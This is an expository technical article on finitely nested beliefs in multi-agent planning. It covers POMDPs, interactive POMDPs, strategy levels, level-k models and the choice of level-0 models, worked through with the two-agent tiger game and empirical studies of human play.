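# Finitely nested beliefs in multi-agent decision models: strategy levels and bounded optimality

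## What nested beliefs are and why models cut them off

A nested belief is a belief about someone else's belief, such as a poker player's belief that her opponent thinks she is a bluffer. Nested beliefs matter to an agent that plans among other planners, because what the others do depends on what they believe, including what they believe about that agent. An agent's belief hierarchy consists of its beliefs about the world, about others' beliefs about the world, about others' beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on, with no natural last level. Game theorists have mostly studied the whole infinite hierarchy, while people who build artificial agents have mostly cut it off after a few levels. Where they cut it off affects both what an agent can compute and which opponents it can understand.

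### Planning alone, and planning around noise

The artificial-intelligence work on this subject starts from a model with a single agent in it, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has six parts. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ the set of actions open to the agent. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ turns state $s$ into state $s'$. The agent never sees the state. It gets an observation from a set $\Omega$, and the observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$. The reward function $R(s,a)$ encodes what the agent wants. Since it cannot see the state, the agent carries a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each state, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

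$$b'(s') = \beta\, O(s',a,o) \sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The sum pushes the old belief through the transition function to get a prediction. Multiplying by $O$ corrects the prediction for what the agent has just observed, and $\beta$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. The new belief holds everything in the agent's past that bears on its future, so the agent can throw the individual observations away. Planning means finding, for every belief, the action with the best total of present and later reward:

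$$U(b) = \max_{a} \Big[ \sum_{s} b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, U(b') \Big]$$

Here $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later.

The usual toy example is the tiger game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent can open either door or listen. Finding the prize earns 10 points, meeting the tiger loses 100, and listening loses 1. When the agent listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. If it starts at 50–50 and hears one growl from the left, it assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left. Opening the right door would then be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it does better to listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to about 0.97 and the value of opening the right door to about +6.7. With one move left, opening the right door and listening are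 equally good when the probability is 0.9.

Suppose a second person in the room sometimes opens a door, after which the tiger is again placed at random. A plain POMDP cannot represent this person as an agent, so the designer has to adjust $T$ to allow for doors that open by themselves. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, worked through this case with each door opening at random with probability 0.1 per turn. Earlier evidence then becomes less reliable over time. The tiger has a 20% chance of being reset between the first growl and the second, so the belief falls from 0.85 to 0.78 before the second growl raises it to about 0.95, instead of 0.97.

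The other, worse effect is that the agent cannot learn how often the other person opens a door. The 0.1 is part of the transition function, which never changes, and the agent's belief is only about where the tiger is. If the other person touches no door for a hundred turns, the agent still expects a door to open with the same probability on turn 101.

Adding the other agent's door-opening rate to $S$ as a hidden variable could repair this, since the agent would then learn the rate like anything else. But the rate is already a small, not very good model of the other agent. A sensible person opens a door when she feels sure where the tiger is, so the model should track her belief.

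### Beliefs all the way up

Her belief depends in turn on what she thinks the first agent is doing, because the first agent's door-opening also moves the tiger. From here the regress is hard to avoid. Game theorists met it in the 1960s, in games where players do not know each other's payoffs. Pintér (2018), in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, writes the construction out layer by layer. With $\Delta(X)$ for the set of all probability distributions over $X$, and $N$ for the set of players:

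$$T_0 = S, \qquad T_n = T_{n-1} \times \Delta(T_{n-1})^N$$

Layer $T_0$ of the belief hierarchy contains the states of nature. $T_1$ adds each player's belief about those states, $T_2$ adds each player's belief about everything in $T_1$, and so on without end. (The $T$ here does not refer to the transition function.) Because a belief about $T_1$ already implies a belief about $T_0$, theorists require coherency, which means that a player's higher-order beliefs must agree with the lower-order ones wherever they overlap.

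The infinite list is hard to work with directly, so in 1967–68 John Harsanyi proposed representing it implicitly. In his approach, each player has a *type*, and each type has a probability distribution over the state of nature and the other players' types. Suppose two agents each start at 50–50 about the tiger and each privately listen once, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Each agent then has two possible types, "heard left" and "heard right". The type "heard left" assigns 0.85 to the tiger being on the left and 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 to the other agent having heard left too. The other agent's types have the same kind of probabilities, so two types per agent are enough to work out what the first agent believes about the second's belief, what it believes the second believes about its own, and so on to any depth.

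Harsanyi's shortcut left open whether some hierarchies might correspond to no type. Mertens and Zamir (1985) and Brandenburger and Dekel (1993) instead started with the coherent hierarchies and built a space of types from them, under topological assumptions about the set of states. Pintér proves without those assumptions that every hierarchy is a type. Infinite hierarchies are therefore mathematically sound.

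In Harsanyi's games, the players' private characteristics come from a probability distribution that is common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Albrecht and Stone's (2018) survey, *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, calls this assumption elegant for analysing equilibria but rather impractical for an agent that has to deal with strangers. Without the common distribution, the agent's designer needs another way to specify the beliefs at every level of nesting.

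### Reasons to stop

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi say they use finite nesting for computability. They write that an agent with infinitely nested beliefs corresponds to a function from observations to actions that no program can compute. In a footnote they add that there are uncountably many types but only countably many computable models, so many types are not computable models. The counting argument is correct, but it supports finite nesting less than it seems to. An agent whose whole belief is one real number between 0 and 1 already has uncountably many types, so uncountability doesn't distinguish infinite nesting from no nesting.

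They differ in the structure of the calculation. To predict agent $j$'s action, agent $i$ has to solve $j$'s decision problem. That problem contains $i$'s own decision problem as $j$ sees it, which in turn contains another version of $j$'s. A procedure with no bottom layer never returns an answer. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe belief updates and optimal actions under infinite nesting as "only asymptotically computable" in general, meaning that longer calculations can get closer to the solution without reaching it.

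Some models keep the infinite nesting. *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs* (Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling, 2008) presents an algorithm that keeps a finite record of the histories each agent might have experienced, with their probabilities, and recovers beliefs at any depth from it. In the worst case the record grows exponentially with the length of the interaction, though in several of the test problems it stayed the same size. The algorithm relies on the assumption that every agent follows a fixed policy that all the others know. The two-type tiger example is tractable for much the same reason. Infinitely nested beliefs can therefore be tractable when no agent has to work out what the others will choose, but an agent planning among others whose policies it doesn't know has to do this.

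An older argument for stopping rests on limited information rather than computation. In *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling*, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1995) argued that a real agent runs out of information at some depth. It may know something about another agent's situation and a little about how that agent sees it, but the nesting ends where it knows nothing further. In *On Decision-Theoretic Approach to Game Theory*, Gmytrasiewicz (2002) made this an explicit assumption that the structure of models is finite, and contrasted it with the common-knowledge assumption of classical game theory. He cited Halpern and Moses's result that agents whose messages can get lost, or can take an uncertain time to arrive, cannot reach common knowledge in finite time unless they are willing to assume more than they know.

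These two reasons justify different ways of ending the nesting. A uniform distribution over the other agent's actions fairly represents what an agent knows when it has run out of information. But when an agent stops because further nesting would take too much computation, the bottom layer stands in for something it might have worked out. Most current work cuts off nesting for the second reason. A contribution to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which proposes dropping explicit nesting altogether, still describes recursive nesting as the standard paradigm and identifies its main problem as the exponential growth of computation with depth.

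### From payoff matrices to the interactive POMDP

The Recursive Modeling Method, which Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee began developing in 1991 to coordinate robots in a nuclear reactor, was an early working version of cut-off nesting. An agent writes its own decision as a payoff matrix, then lists alternative models of the other agent and gives each a probability. An intentional model contains a payoff matrix for the other agent and, nested inside, that agent's own models of others. A no-information model spreads probability evenly over the other agent's actions. A sub-intentional model represents the other agent as a mechanism; Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee give the example of an object that may be a piece of furniture and will presumably stay still. The method solves this tree of models from the leaves upward.

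Their 1995 example has two robots and two observation points. Information from point 1 is worth 2, and information from point 2 is worth 4. Both robots benefit from whatever either one gathers, but each bears only its own travel cost. For robot 1, that cost is 1 to reach point 1 and 2 to reach point 2. Trees stand between robot 2 and point 2, and robot 1 believes there is only a 0.1 chance that robot 2 can see through them. Robot 1 has no information about how robot 2 models it, so the nesting ends there with uniform distributions. If robot 2 cannot see point 2, its best move is to stay put and rely on robot 1 to gather information. If it can see point 2, its best move is to go there. Robot 1 therefore expects robot 2 to stay put with probability 0.9 and go to point 2 with probability 0.1. Given that forecast, robot 1's expected payoff is 1.4 for going to point 1, 2 for going to point 2,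 and 0.4 for waiting, so it goes to point 2. An equilibrium analysis of the same situation with common knowledge gives two equilibria, one for each way of dividing the work, and no way to choose between them.

This method solves for a single choice at one moment. In his 2002 paper, Gmytrasiewicz included models of other agents in the state of a Markov decision process. The 2005 framework, the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), added a full account of belief updating and planning over time. Doshi, Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee later reviewed this line of work in *Recursively modeling other agents for decision making* (2020). The framework is still in use. *NestRL* (2026) models a robot that adapts to a human partner as an I-POMDP with two levels of nesting, while acknowledging that people sometimes do not reason recursively at all.

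Economists independently developed a similar idea, level-k models, from laboratory experiments in the 1990s. People's choices in simple games seemed to reflect one, two or three steps of reasoning about what others would do, and seldom more. Level-k models describe how people play, while the I-POMDP is a more complex model that prescribes how an agent should act given its beliefs.

The central piece of that machinery is the *interactive state*, a pair $(s, m_j)$ made of a physical state and a model of the other agent. Agent $i$'s belief is a probability distribution over such pairs, so it can learn about $j$ in the same way that it learns about the world. An *intentional model* gives $j$ beliefs and preferences and assumes that $j$ acts rationally on them. It amounts to a type in Harsanyi's sense, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi split into two parts:

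$$\theta_j = \langle b_j, \hat\theta_j \rangle$$

The first part, $b_j$, is $j$'s belief. The second, $\hat\theta_j$, is $j$'s *frame*: its actions, possible observations, transition and observation functions, rewards, and optimality criterion (whether it adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps, discounts them, or averages them). The belief and frame are enough to compute $j$'s best action. A *subintentional model* predicts $j$'s actions without using a belief or frame. It might be a uniform distribution, a fixed but unknown distribution that $i$ estimates from experience, or a small finite-state machine.

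The *strategy level* $l$ is the number of nested layers. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats other agents as noise, so its decision problem is an ordinary POMDP like the one above. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 models of the other agent. In general, a level-$l$ agent has beliefs about models of level $l-1$ and below.

### The two-agent tiger game

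In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's test case, two agents, $i$ and $j$, face the same two doors. They act at the same time, and neither sees what the other does. The rewards are again 10 for the prize, −100 for the tiger and −1 for listening. Each agent's reward depends only on its own action and the tiger's position. The tiger stays where it is if both agents listen, but if either opens a door, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at the next step.

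An agent that listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. It also gets evidence about the other agent's action: a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence. The signal that matches that action has probability 0.9, and each of the other two has probability 0.05. So if both agents listen and the tiger is on the left, agent $i$ hears "growl left, silence" with probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765. An agent that opens a door learns nothing that turn, because all six combinations of growl and creak are then equally likely.

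If $i$ already knows $j$'s frame and takes $j$ to be a level-0 type, the only thing $i$ doesn't know about $j$ is the probability $j$ assigns to "tiger left". The interactive state (left, 0.85) then means that the tiger is on the left and $j$ is 85% sure of it. Even in this tiny game, $i$'s belief is a distribution over two copies of the interval from 0 to 1, one for each tiger location.

In this game, neither agent can take anything from the other. Agent $j$ can affect $i$ only by resetting the tiger's position, which spoils the evidence $i$ has given up reward to gather. The game is therefore good for showing how nested beliefs work, but not much use for studying how a deeper reasoner might exploit a shallower one.

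### Level numbers do not match across papers

Much of the literature uses "level 1" or "depth 0" without specifying which of several counts it means. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on the I-POMDP but numbers agents by "depth of mentalising" (DoM), which starts at −1. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025), which represents games as influence diagrams, assigns the depth to the whole diagram and solves it by removing one layer at a time.

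| Convention | Where the count starts | What sits there | One step up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k models | Level 0 | A non-strategic player, for instance one who picks at random | Best response to level 0 |
| I-POMDP strategy level (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi) | Level 0 | A POMDP planner that treats others as noise | Beliefs about the state and about level-0 models |
| Depth of mentalising (Alon and colleagues) | DoM(−1) | A subintentional agent that reacts without modelling anyone | DoM(0), which infers what kind of DoM(−1) agent it faces |
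| Belief hierarchies in game theory (Pintér) | First order | Beliefs about states of nature | Beliefs that also cover others' first-order beliefs |
| Nested filtering (Zettlemoyer and colleagues) | Zeroth level | Beliefs about the state | Beliefs about the state and others' zeroth-level beliefs |
| Influence diagrams (*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*) | Depth 0 | A diagram with no further subjective models inside it | A diagram whose agents hold beliefs about depth-0 diagrams |

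Converting between them takes more than adding or subtracting one. An agent that assumes its opponent acts at random and plans the best response is at level 1 in a level-k model. In an I-POMDP it is at level 0, because it treats the opponent's actions as noise in the environment. If the agent instead keeps several hypotheses about the opponent's fixed habits and learns which is right, Alon and colleagues would call it DoM(0). But it is at level 1 by Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's definition, which counts subintentional models among the level-0 models that a level-1 agent has beliefs about.

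## Choosing what sits at level 0

Each level of a nested model predicts the level below it, so the designer must choose the bottom level before computing the others. Level-k theorists usually pick something simple. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (2025) describes a level-0 player as choosing a non-strategic baseline action, often a random or focal (prominent) one. An I-POMDP designer has more options, because Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow both subintentional models and level-0 types at the bottom.

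### Models without beliefs

The no-information model gives every action the same probability. In the two-agent tiger game, agent $i$ would expect $j$ to listen, open the left door or open the right door with probability 1/3 each on every turn, regardless of what had happened before. The model needs only a list of $j$'s actions, so it is a reasonable first guess about an unfamiliar agent. *Bounded-Rational Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Guan, Maity and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a chase between two vehicles in a gusty wind. The level-0 evader picks each of four headings with probability 1/4 wherever it is, even beside an obstacle, and the level-1 pursuer computes its best response to that behavior.

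One weakness is that the prediction depends on how the designer lists the actions. If the designer splits "listen" into "listen at the left door" and "listen at the right door", the probability that $j$ listens rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although nothing about $j$ has changed.

Fictitious play assumes that $j$ draws its actions from a fixed distribution that $i$ doesn't know. Agent $i$ starts with a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary past observations, and then counts what $j$ does. If $i$ starts with one imaginary observation of each of the three actions, then sees $j$ listen nine times and open the left door once, it predicts listening with probability (9 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 77%. The left door gets 15% and the right door 8%. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that fictitious play is, strictly speaking, an ensemble of models, one for each possible distribution.

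Fictitious play needs a record of $j$'s actions. In the tiger game, $i$ hears only creaks or silence, which indicate $j$'s action correctly 90% of the time, so $i$'s counts are uncertain. Fictitious play suits a long interaction with an opponent of steady habits, but it doesn't capture any connection between what $j$ hears and what $j$ does next.

A finite-state controller can represent that connection. It is a small machine in which each internal state prescribes an action and each observation determines the next state. Five states are enough for a $j$ that tracks how many more growls it has heard from one side than the other, listens while the difference is zero or one, and opens the opposite door when it reaches two. To use such a model, $i$ must know the machine's structure, either from $j$'s design or from a long record of its behaviour, and estimate which state $j$ is in now. The model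 suits an opponent that follows a known routine, but the routine doesn't change when the incentives do. If the penalty for meeting the tiger fell from 100 points to 5, this machine would still listen until the difference reached two.

### The level-0 planner and its noise

A level-0 type would open a door after one growl in that case, because it is a POMDP planner that works out its best action from its rewards and its belief about the tiger. To use this model, agent $i$ needs $j$'s frame and some idea of what $j$ believes, but no record of $j$'s past behaviour. The model suits a competent opponent whose goals $i$ knows and who isn't thinking about $i$ as a planner.

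The designer still has to decide how much noise this planner expects from the other agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's level-0 agent assumes that the other opens each door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8. These figures come from a short calculation about an agent with one turn left. Let $p$ be the probability that this agent assigns to the tiger being on the left. As in the single-agent game, it opens the right door when $p$ is above 0.9 and, by symmetry, the left door when $p$ is below 0.1. In between it listens. Now suppose an observer has no idea what this agent believes and treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then

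$$\Pr(\text{open left}) = \Pr(p < 0.1) = 0.1, \qquad \Pr(\text{listen}) = 0.8, \qquad \Pr(\text{open right}) = \Pr(p > 0.9) = 0.1.$$

A uniform distribution over beliefs therefore gives a quite different prediction from a uniform distribution over actions, though both express ignorance. If the level-0 agent assigned probability 1/3 to each action instead, it would expect the tiger to be reset on two turns out of three. Two growls from the left would raise its belief that the tiger is on the left to only 0.90, compared with 0.95 under the 0.1/0.8/0.1 noise. Opening the right door would be barely better than listening again.

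A level-0 agent is supposed to have no beliefs about anyone's beliefs, but this derivation bases the agent's noise on such a belief. In effect, the designer has done one step of level-1 reasoning and stored the answer as constants.

The calculation avoids circularity only because it concerns the last turn, when it doesn't matter whether the tiger moves afterwards. With two turns left, the agent's plan depends on how likely it thinks the tiger is to move while it listens, so the designer has to assume a noise distribution in order to calculate one. An agent that assumes the 0.1/0.8/0.1 noise will open a door with two turns left only if it is at least 95.5% sure where the tiger is. The same uniform distribution over beliefs then gives a probability of about 4.5% for opening each door, instead of 10%.

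The constants also stay the same whatever the agent learns. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe a three-turn game in which a level-1 agent starts with no information about $j$'s belief, listens, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. They calculate that the agent then expects $j$ to open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right door with probability 0.025 on the next turn. A level-0 agent in the same position still assumes 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

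### How the bottom level affects the levels above

In a well-known guessing game, each of many players picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players guess $g_0$ on average, a level-1 player guesses two-thirds of that, a level-2 player guesses two-thirds of the level-1 guess, and so on, so a level-$k$ player guesses $g_k = (2/3)^k g_0$. A modeller might assume that level-0 players guess at random, which makes their average 50, or that they are drawn to the largest number, 100.

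| Level | Guess if level 0 averages 50 | Guess if level 0 picks 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 29.6 |

The gap between the columns shrinks by a third at each level, but it takes ten levels to fall below one point. The choice of level 0 also changes what the modeller infers from a guess. Someone who guesses 44 is a level-2 player according to the right-hand column, but falls between level 0 and level 1 according to the left-hand one.

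The two columns in this game converge on zero, but in other games the effect of the bottom level doesn't fade. *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulates a self-driving car that meets a human driver at a crossing with no traffic lights. The level-0 driver wants to make progress, like every other driver, but treats other vehicles as stationary obstacles, and so doesn't allow for a car about to cross its path. A level-1 driver expects this and is cautious, so a level-2 driver, who expects caution, is aggressive. The self-driving car starts with equal probabilities on level 1 and level 2, watches the other driver for a few steps, and then goes first if it has inferred level 1 or gives way if it has inferred level 2.

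If the level-0 driver instead always stopped at crossings, level 1 would be aggressive and level 2 cautious. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on their choice of level 0. They generate the simulated human drivers from the same models that the car uses to interpret them, so the simulations show that the inference works when the level-0 assumption is correct, but can't show whether that assumption fits real drivers.

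### Fitting level 0 to data

When the aim is to predict people, the modeller can estimate level 0 instead of assuming it. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, did this with 13,863 choices from 142 two-player games, taken from ten earlier studies. All the games were one-shot, with both players choosing at the same time. Wright and Leyton-Brown count behaviour as non-strategic if it doesn't respond to explicit beliefs about what others will do. Their level-0 player can therefore look at the payoffs and follow simple rules, such as picking the action with the best worst case. They gave each rule $f$ a weight $w_f$ and let the level-0 player choose action $a$ with probability

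$$\pi_0(a) \propto w_0 + \sum_f w_f\, f(a)$$

where $f(a)$ measures how strongly the rule recommends the action and $w_0$ is the weight on choosing at random.

They tried every combination of six rules and scored each one on games that they had left out of the fitting. The best combination used four of the rules, which favour:

- the action with the highest possible payoff
- the action with the best worst case
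- the action that could lead to the most equal payoffs
- in symmetric games, the action that pays best if both players choose it

Adding the remaining rules improved the fit to the training games but worsened predictions for the other games, which is a sign of overfitting. Fairness got the most weight of the four, though nearly half of the total weight stayed on random choice.

The four-rule level 0 improved all three models that Wright and Leyton-Brown tested: a level-k model, a cognitive hierarchy, and a quantal cognitive hierarchy, in which players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them. The improvement is modest per choice, although they describe it as dramatic. With every combination of rules, the quantal model, which was the most accurate, gave the held-out choices between $10^{108}$ and $10^{122}$ times the probability that random guessing did. A better level 0 therefore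 raised that probability by a factor of at most $10^{14}$, or about 2% per choice over the roughly 1,400 choices in each held-out tenth of the data. The other two models started out less accurate and gained more.

Changing the level-0 model also changed the estimated share of level-0 players. The median estimate was 32% with a uniform level 0, 37% with the four rules, and 58% with a version that also took account of the size of the payoffs. Wright and Leyton-Brown take this as evidence against the common view among economists that level-0 players exist only in the minds of higher-level players. The estimates seem to support them, since even the lowest is nearly a third. But all three came from the same data, so part of the increase probably occurred because a richer level 0 can explain choices that would otherwise be attributed to higher levels.

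Neural networks take this approach further. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) describes GameNet, a network that learns extremely complex level-0 behaviour from data, as the state of the art for predicting how people play one-shot games. A network that flexible might learn strategic reasoning as part of level 0, and the levels would then no longer count steps of reasoning. Wright and Leyton-Brown guard against this by requiring each rule to reduce an outcome to a single number, such as the player's own payoff or the sum of both payoffs, so that the rule can't consider the other player's incentives separately. The paper's own network, also called ElementaryNet, is meant to stay non-strategic.

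### The arbitrariness objection

A modeller who can choose any level 0 after seeing the data may be able to explain almost anything. Economists have debated this problem mostly using hide-and-seek games. In one experiment, the players chose among four boxes labelled A, B, A and A. The seeker won by choosing the same box as the hider, and the hider won otherwise. In equilibrium both choose at random, but the players in both roles favoured the A in the middle, seekers more than hiders. In 2007 Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri explained this pattern with a level 0 that favours the boxes that stand out, namely the B and the two at the ends.

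Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, object that level-k theorists tend to tailor level 0 to each game and then judge the theory by how well it fits. They argue that if level 0 is non-strategic, it should depend only on how the options are labelled, not on the rules of the game. They tested this with rows of four or eight boxes, one of which differed from the rest. One group played a game in which they tried to match their partner's choice and another in which they tried to avoid it, while a separate group played hide-and-seek.

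The design makes it unnecessary to guess what level 0 does. People who are trying to match choose whatever level 0 chooses most often, at every level from 1 upwards, so their choices reveal which option that is. It was usually the odd box. The theory then predicts that, among the other roles, only seekers will choose it at level 1, only people trying to avoid a match at level 2, only hiders at level 3, and all three at level 4. Averaged over these three roles, people should therefore choose the odd box at least a third of the time, even when there are eight boxes. They usually chose it less often than the theory allows, even after an adjustment for mistakes. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also showed that finding a plausible level-k model that reproduces the main patterns in hide-and-seek data is weak evidence for the theory, because the search is likely to succeed even if the theory is false.

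Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replies that the freedom in choosing level 0 is much smaller than it looks. Level 0's exact probabilities matter only through the best responses they produce at level 1, so estimating them adds one yes-or-no parameter for whether the end boxes stand out more than the middle one. Crawford and Iriberri had also applied their model to two other published games without fitting anything new, and it described one well and the other fairly well. Crawford considers it unreasonable to require the same level 0 in every game of the new experiment, since even naive players can tell a game of matching from a game of hiding. In matching games, people often look for the rule that would work best if everyone followed it, which isn't level-k reasoning.

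The last point is a fair criticism of the test, which uses matching games to find out what level 0 does. But it also narrows the theory, because someone now has to say in advance which games the theory covers. The parameter count also understates the model's flexibility. To apply the model to a row of playing cards, A-2-3-J, Crawford and Iriberri had to decide that the ace and the jack stand out. This judgement is plausible, but Crawford doubts that a general theory of salience is possible. Wolff (2017), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, measured salience in four experiments instead of relying on judgement, and the model failed to explain behaviour with any of the measures. Wright and Leyton-Brown's approach is less open to the objection, because they use the same rules in every game and test them on games outside the fitted set. However, their rules ignore labels, so they do not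 help in hide-and-seek, where the boxes differ only in their labels.

For someone building an agent, a bad prediction is a bigger risk than a false explanation, and there is less need to choose a single level-0 model. An I-POMDP agent can start with several, such as a fixed habit, a controller and a planner, and shift probability between them as it observes the other agent. This protects it against a poor first guess only if at least one of the models predicts the other agent reasonably well.

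## Building the higher levels

The designer chooses the bottom level, then builds each higher level by repeating one step. In that step, the designer gives one agent beliefs about every model of the other agent up to some level, which puts the first agent one level above the highest of those models.

### From level 0 to level l

Take two agents, $i$ and $j$, and a set $S$ of physical states. At level 0, $j$'s belief is a probability distribution over $S$. Combining a belief with a frame gives a level-0 type. The level-0 types and the subintentional models together make up the level-0 models of $j$:

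$$B_{j,0} = \Delta(S), \qquad \Theta_{j,0} = B_{j,0} \times \hat\Theta_j, \qquad M_{j,0} = \Theta_{j,0} \cup SM_j$$

$B$, $\Theta$ and $M$ are the sets of beliefs, types and models. $\hat\Theta_j$ is the set of frames that $j$ might have, and $SM_j$ is the set of subintentional models of $j$.

A level-1 belief of $i$ is a distribution over pairs, each made of a physical state and a level-0 model of $j$. Adding a frame for $i$ gives a level-1 type. The level-1 models of $i$ are these types plus all the level-0 models of $i$. A level-2 belief of $j$ is then a distribution over physical states and level-1 models of $i$. For every level $l$ from 1 upwards,

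$$B_{i,l} = \Delta(S \times M_{j,l-1}), \qquad \Theta_{i,l} = B_{i,l} \times \hat\Theta_i, \qquad M_{i,l} = \Theta_{i,l} \cup M_{i,l-1}$$

and the same holds with $i$ and $j$ exchanged.

Agent $j$'s beliefs include a model of $i$, which can be wrong. For example, $i$ may hear growls with 85% accuracy and yet think that $j$ believes $i$ is deaf. The construction allows this because a frame includes an observation function, and the frame that $j$ attributes to $i$ need not match $i$'s real one.

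The finitely nested I-POMDP that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define for agent $i$ at strategy level $l$ has the same six parts as a POMDP, but interactive states take the place of physical ones:

$$IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1}$$

The transition, observation and reward functions now depend on joint actions in $A = A_i \times A_j$, each of which pairs an action of $i$ with an action of $j$. The rewards $R_i$ may depend on the whole interactive state, so $i$'s reward could depend on whether $j$'s beliefs are accurate, although usually only the physical state matters. A third agent would add a third component to each interactive state. At level 0 there are no models to include, so $IS_{i,0} = S$.

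An I-POMDP agent's own beliefs don't need a separate coherency condition, because the agent has a single joint distribution over the tiger and the models of $j$. Summing that distribution over the models of $j$ gives the agent's belief about the tiger, so the two cannot conflict.

Some later work uses a narrower definition. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, set $IS_{i,l} = S \times \Theta_{j,l-1}$, which keeps only the types exactly one level down. *NestRL* also describes a level-2 agent as having beliefs about level-1 partners. This definition excludes fewer opponents than it seems to if the designer keeps the subintentional models. A level-1 agent that is certain the other agent picks its actions from a fixed distribution updates and plans exactly like a level-0 agent that assumes the same distribution as noise. A level-2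 agent can therefore still represent a level-0 opponent as a level-1 agent with that belief. But Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz leave subintentional models out of their experiments, so in the tiger game their level-2 agent cannot exactly represent an opponent that treats it as noise.

### Two assumptions about autonomy

In an ordinary POMDP, an action can change any part of the state, and an observation can depend on any part of it. An interactive state includes $j$'s beliefs and rewards, so without some restriction $i$ could have an action that directly sets $j$'s belief to 0.9. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi rule this out with two assumptions, which they regard as expressing the agents' autonomy.

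*Model non-manipulability* means that no agent's action directly changes another agent's model. This assumption rules out "mind control". Agent $i$ can influence $j$'s beliefs only by doing something that $j$ may observe, such as opening a door that creaks. The transition function therefore only needs to cover physical states, $T_i: S \times A \times S \to [0,1]$.

*Model non-observability* means that no agent directly observes another agent's model. In the tiger game, if $i$ could see that $j$ was 97% sure the tiger was on the left, $i$ would benefit from all the growls $j$ had heard without listening itself. The assumption rules this out, so $i$ has to infer $j$'s belief from indirect evidence. The observation function is therefore also limited to physical states, $O_i: S \times A \times \Omega_i \to [0,1]$.

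Neither assumption rules out communication. A spoken message is an action by one agent that leads to an observation by the other, and the listener can decide how far to trust it. An agent can also interfere with another's senses, provided the designer treats this as a physical fact. If $i$ can block $j$'s ears, $S$ must include a variable for whether they are blocked.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use non-manipulability to hold $j$'s frame constant from one step to the next when they derive the belief update. A constant frame is a slightly stronger requirement than the assumption they state, which concerns only the effects of agents' actions. If $j$ grew hungrier and came to value the prize more, its frame would change without anyone having manipulated it. The designer can keep the frame constant by including $j$'s hunger in $S$ and making $j$'s reward depend on it. Two computer programs that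 can read each other's source code are a harder case, because each can observe the other's model.

### The tiger game at levels 0, 1 and 2

A level-0 belief about the tiger is a pair of probabilities, such as 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. Since they add up to one, the single number $p = 0.7$ is enough to specify the belief.

If $j$ is again a level-0 type with a known frame, agent $i$'s level-1 belief consists of two curves over the possible values of $p_j$, the probability that $j$ assigns to the tiger being on the left. One curve is for the case where the tiger is on the left, and the other is for the case where it is on the right. The area under each curve is $i$'s probability for that location, so the two areas add up to one. If $i$ were also unsure which of two frames $j$ had, it would need four curves.

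In all three of these level-1 beliefs, $i$ is at 50–50 about the tiger:

| What $i$ thinks about $j$ | If the tiger is on the left | If the tiger is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| $j$ is at 50–50 too | 0.5, all at $p_j = 0.5$ | 0.5, all at $p_j = 0.5$ |
| $j$ could believe anything | 0.5, spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5, spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
| $j$ knows where the tiger is | 0.5, all at $p_j = 1$ | 0.5, all at $p_j = 0$ |

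The last row shows why $i$ needs a joint distribution. If $i$ stored its belief about the tiger separately from its belief about $j$, it could record that each location was equally likely and that $j$ was certain of one or the other, but not that $j$ was right.

At level 2, $i$ has beliefs about level-1 models of $j$, and each of these contains a pair of curves describing what $j$ thinks about $i$. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz use an example with two possible level-1 beliefs for $j$. In one of them, $j$ has no idea what $i$ believes. In the other, $j$ thinks that $i$ probably knows where the tiger is. Agent $i$ considers these equally likely and has no idea where the tiger is itself. If it also treats the two questions as independent, its belief has four points with a probability of 0.25 each:

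$$(\text{left}, b_j'), \quad (\text{left}, b_j''), \quad (\text{right}, b_j'), \quad (\text{right}, b_j'')$$

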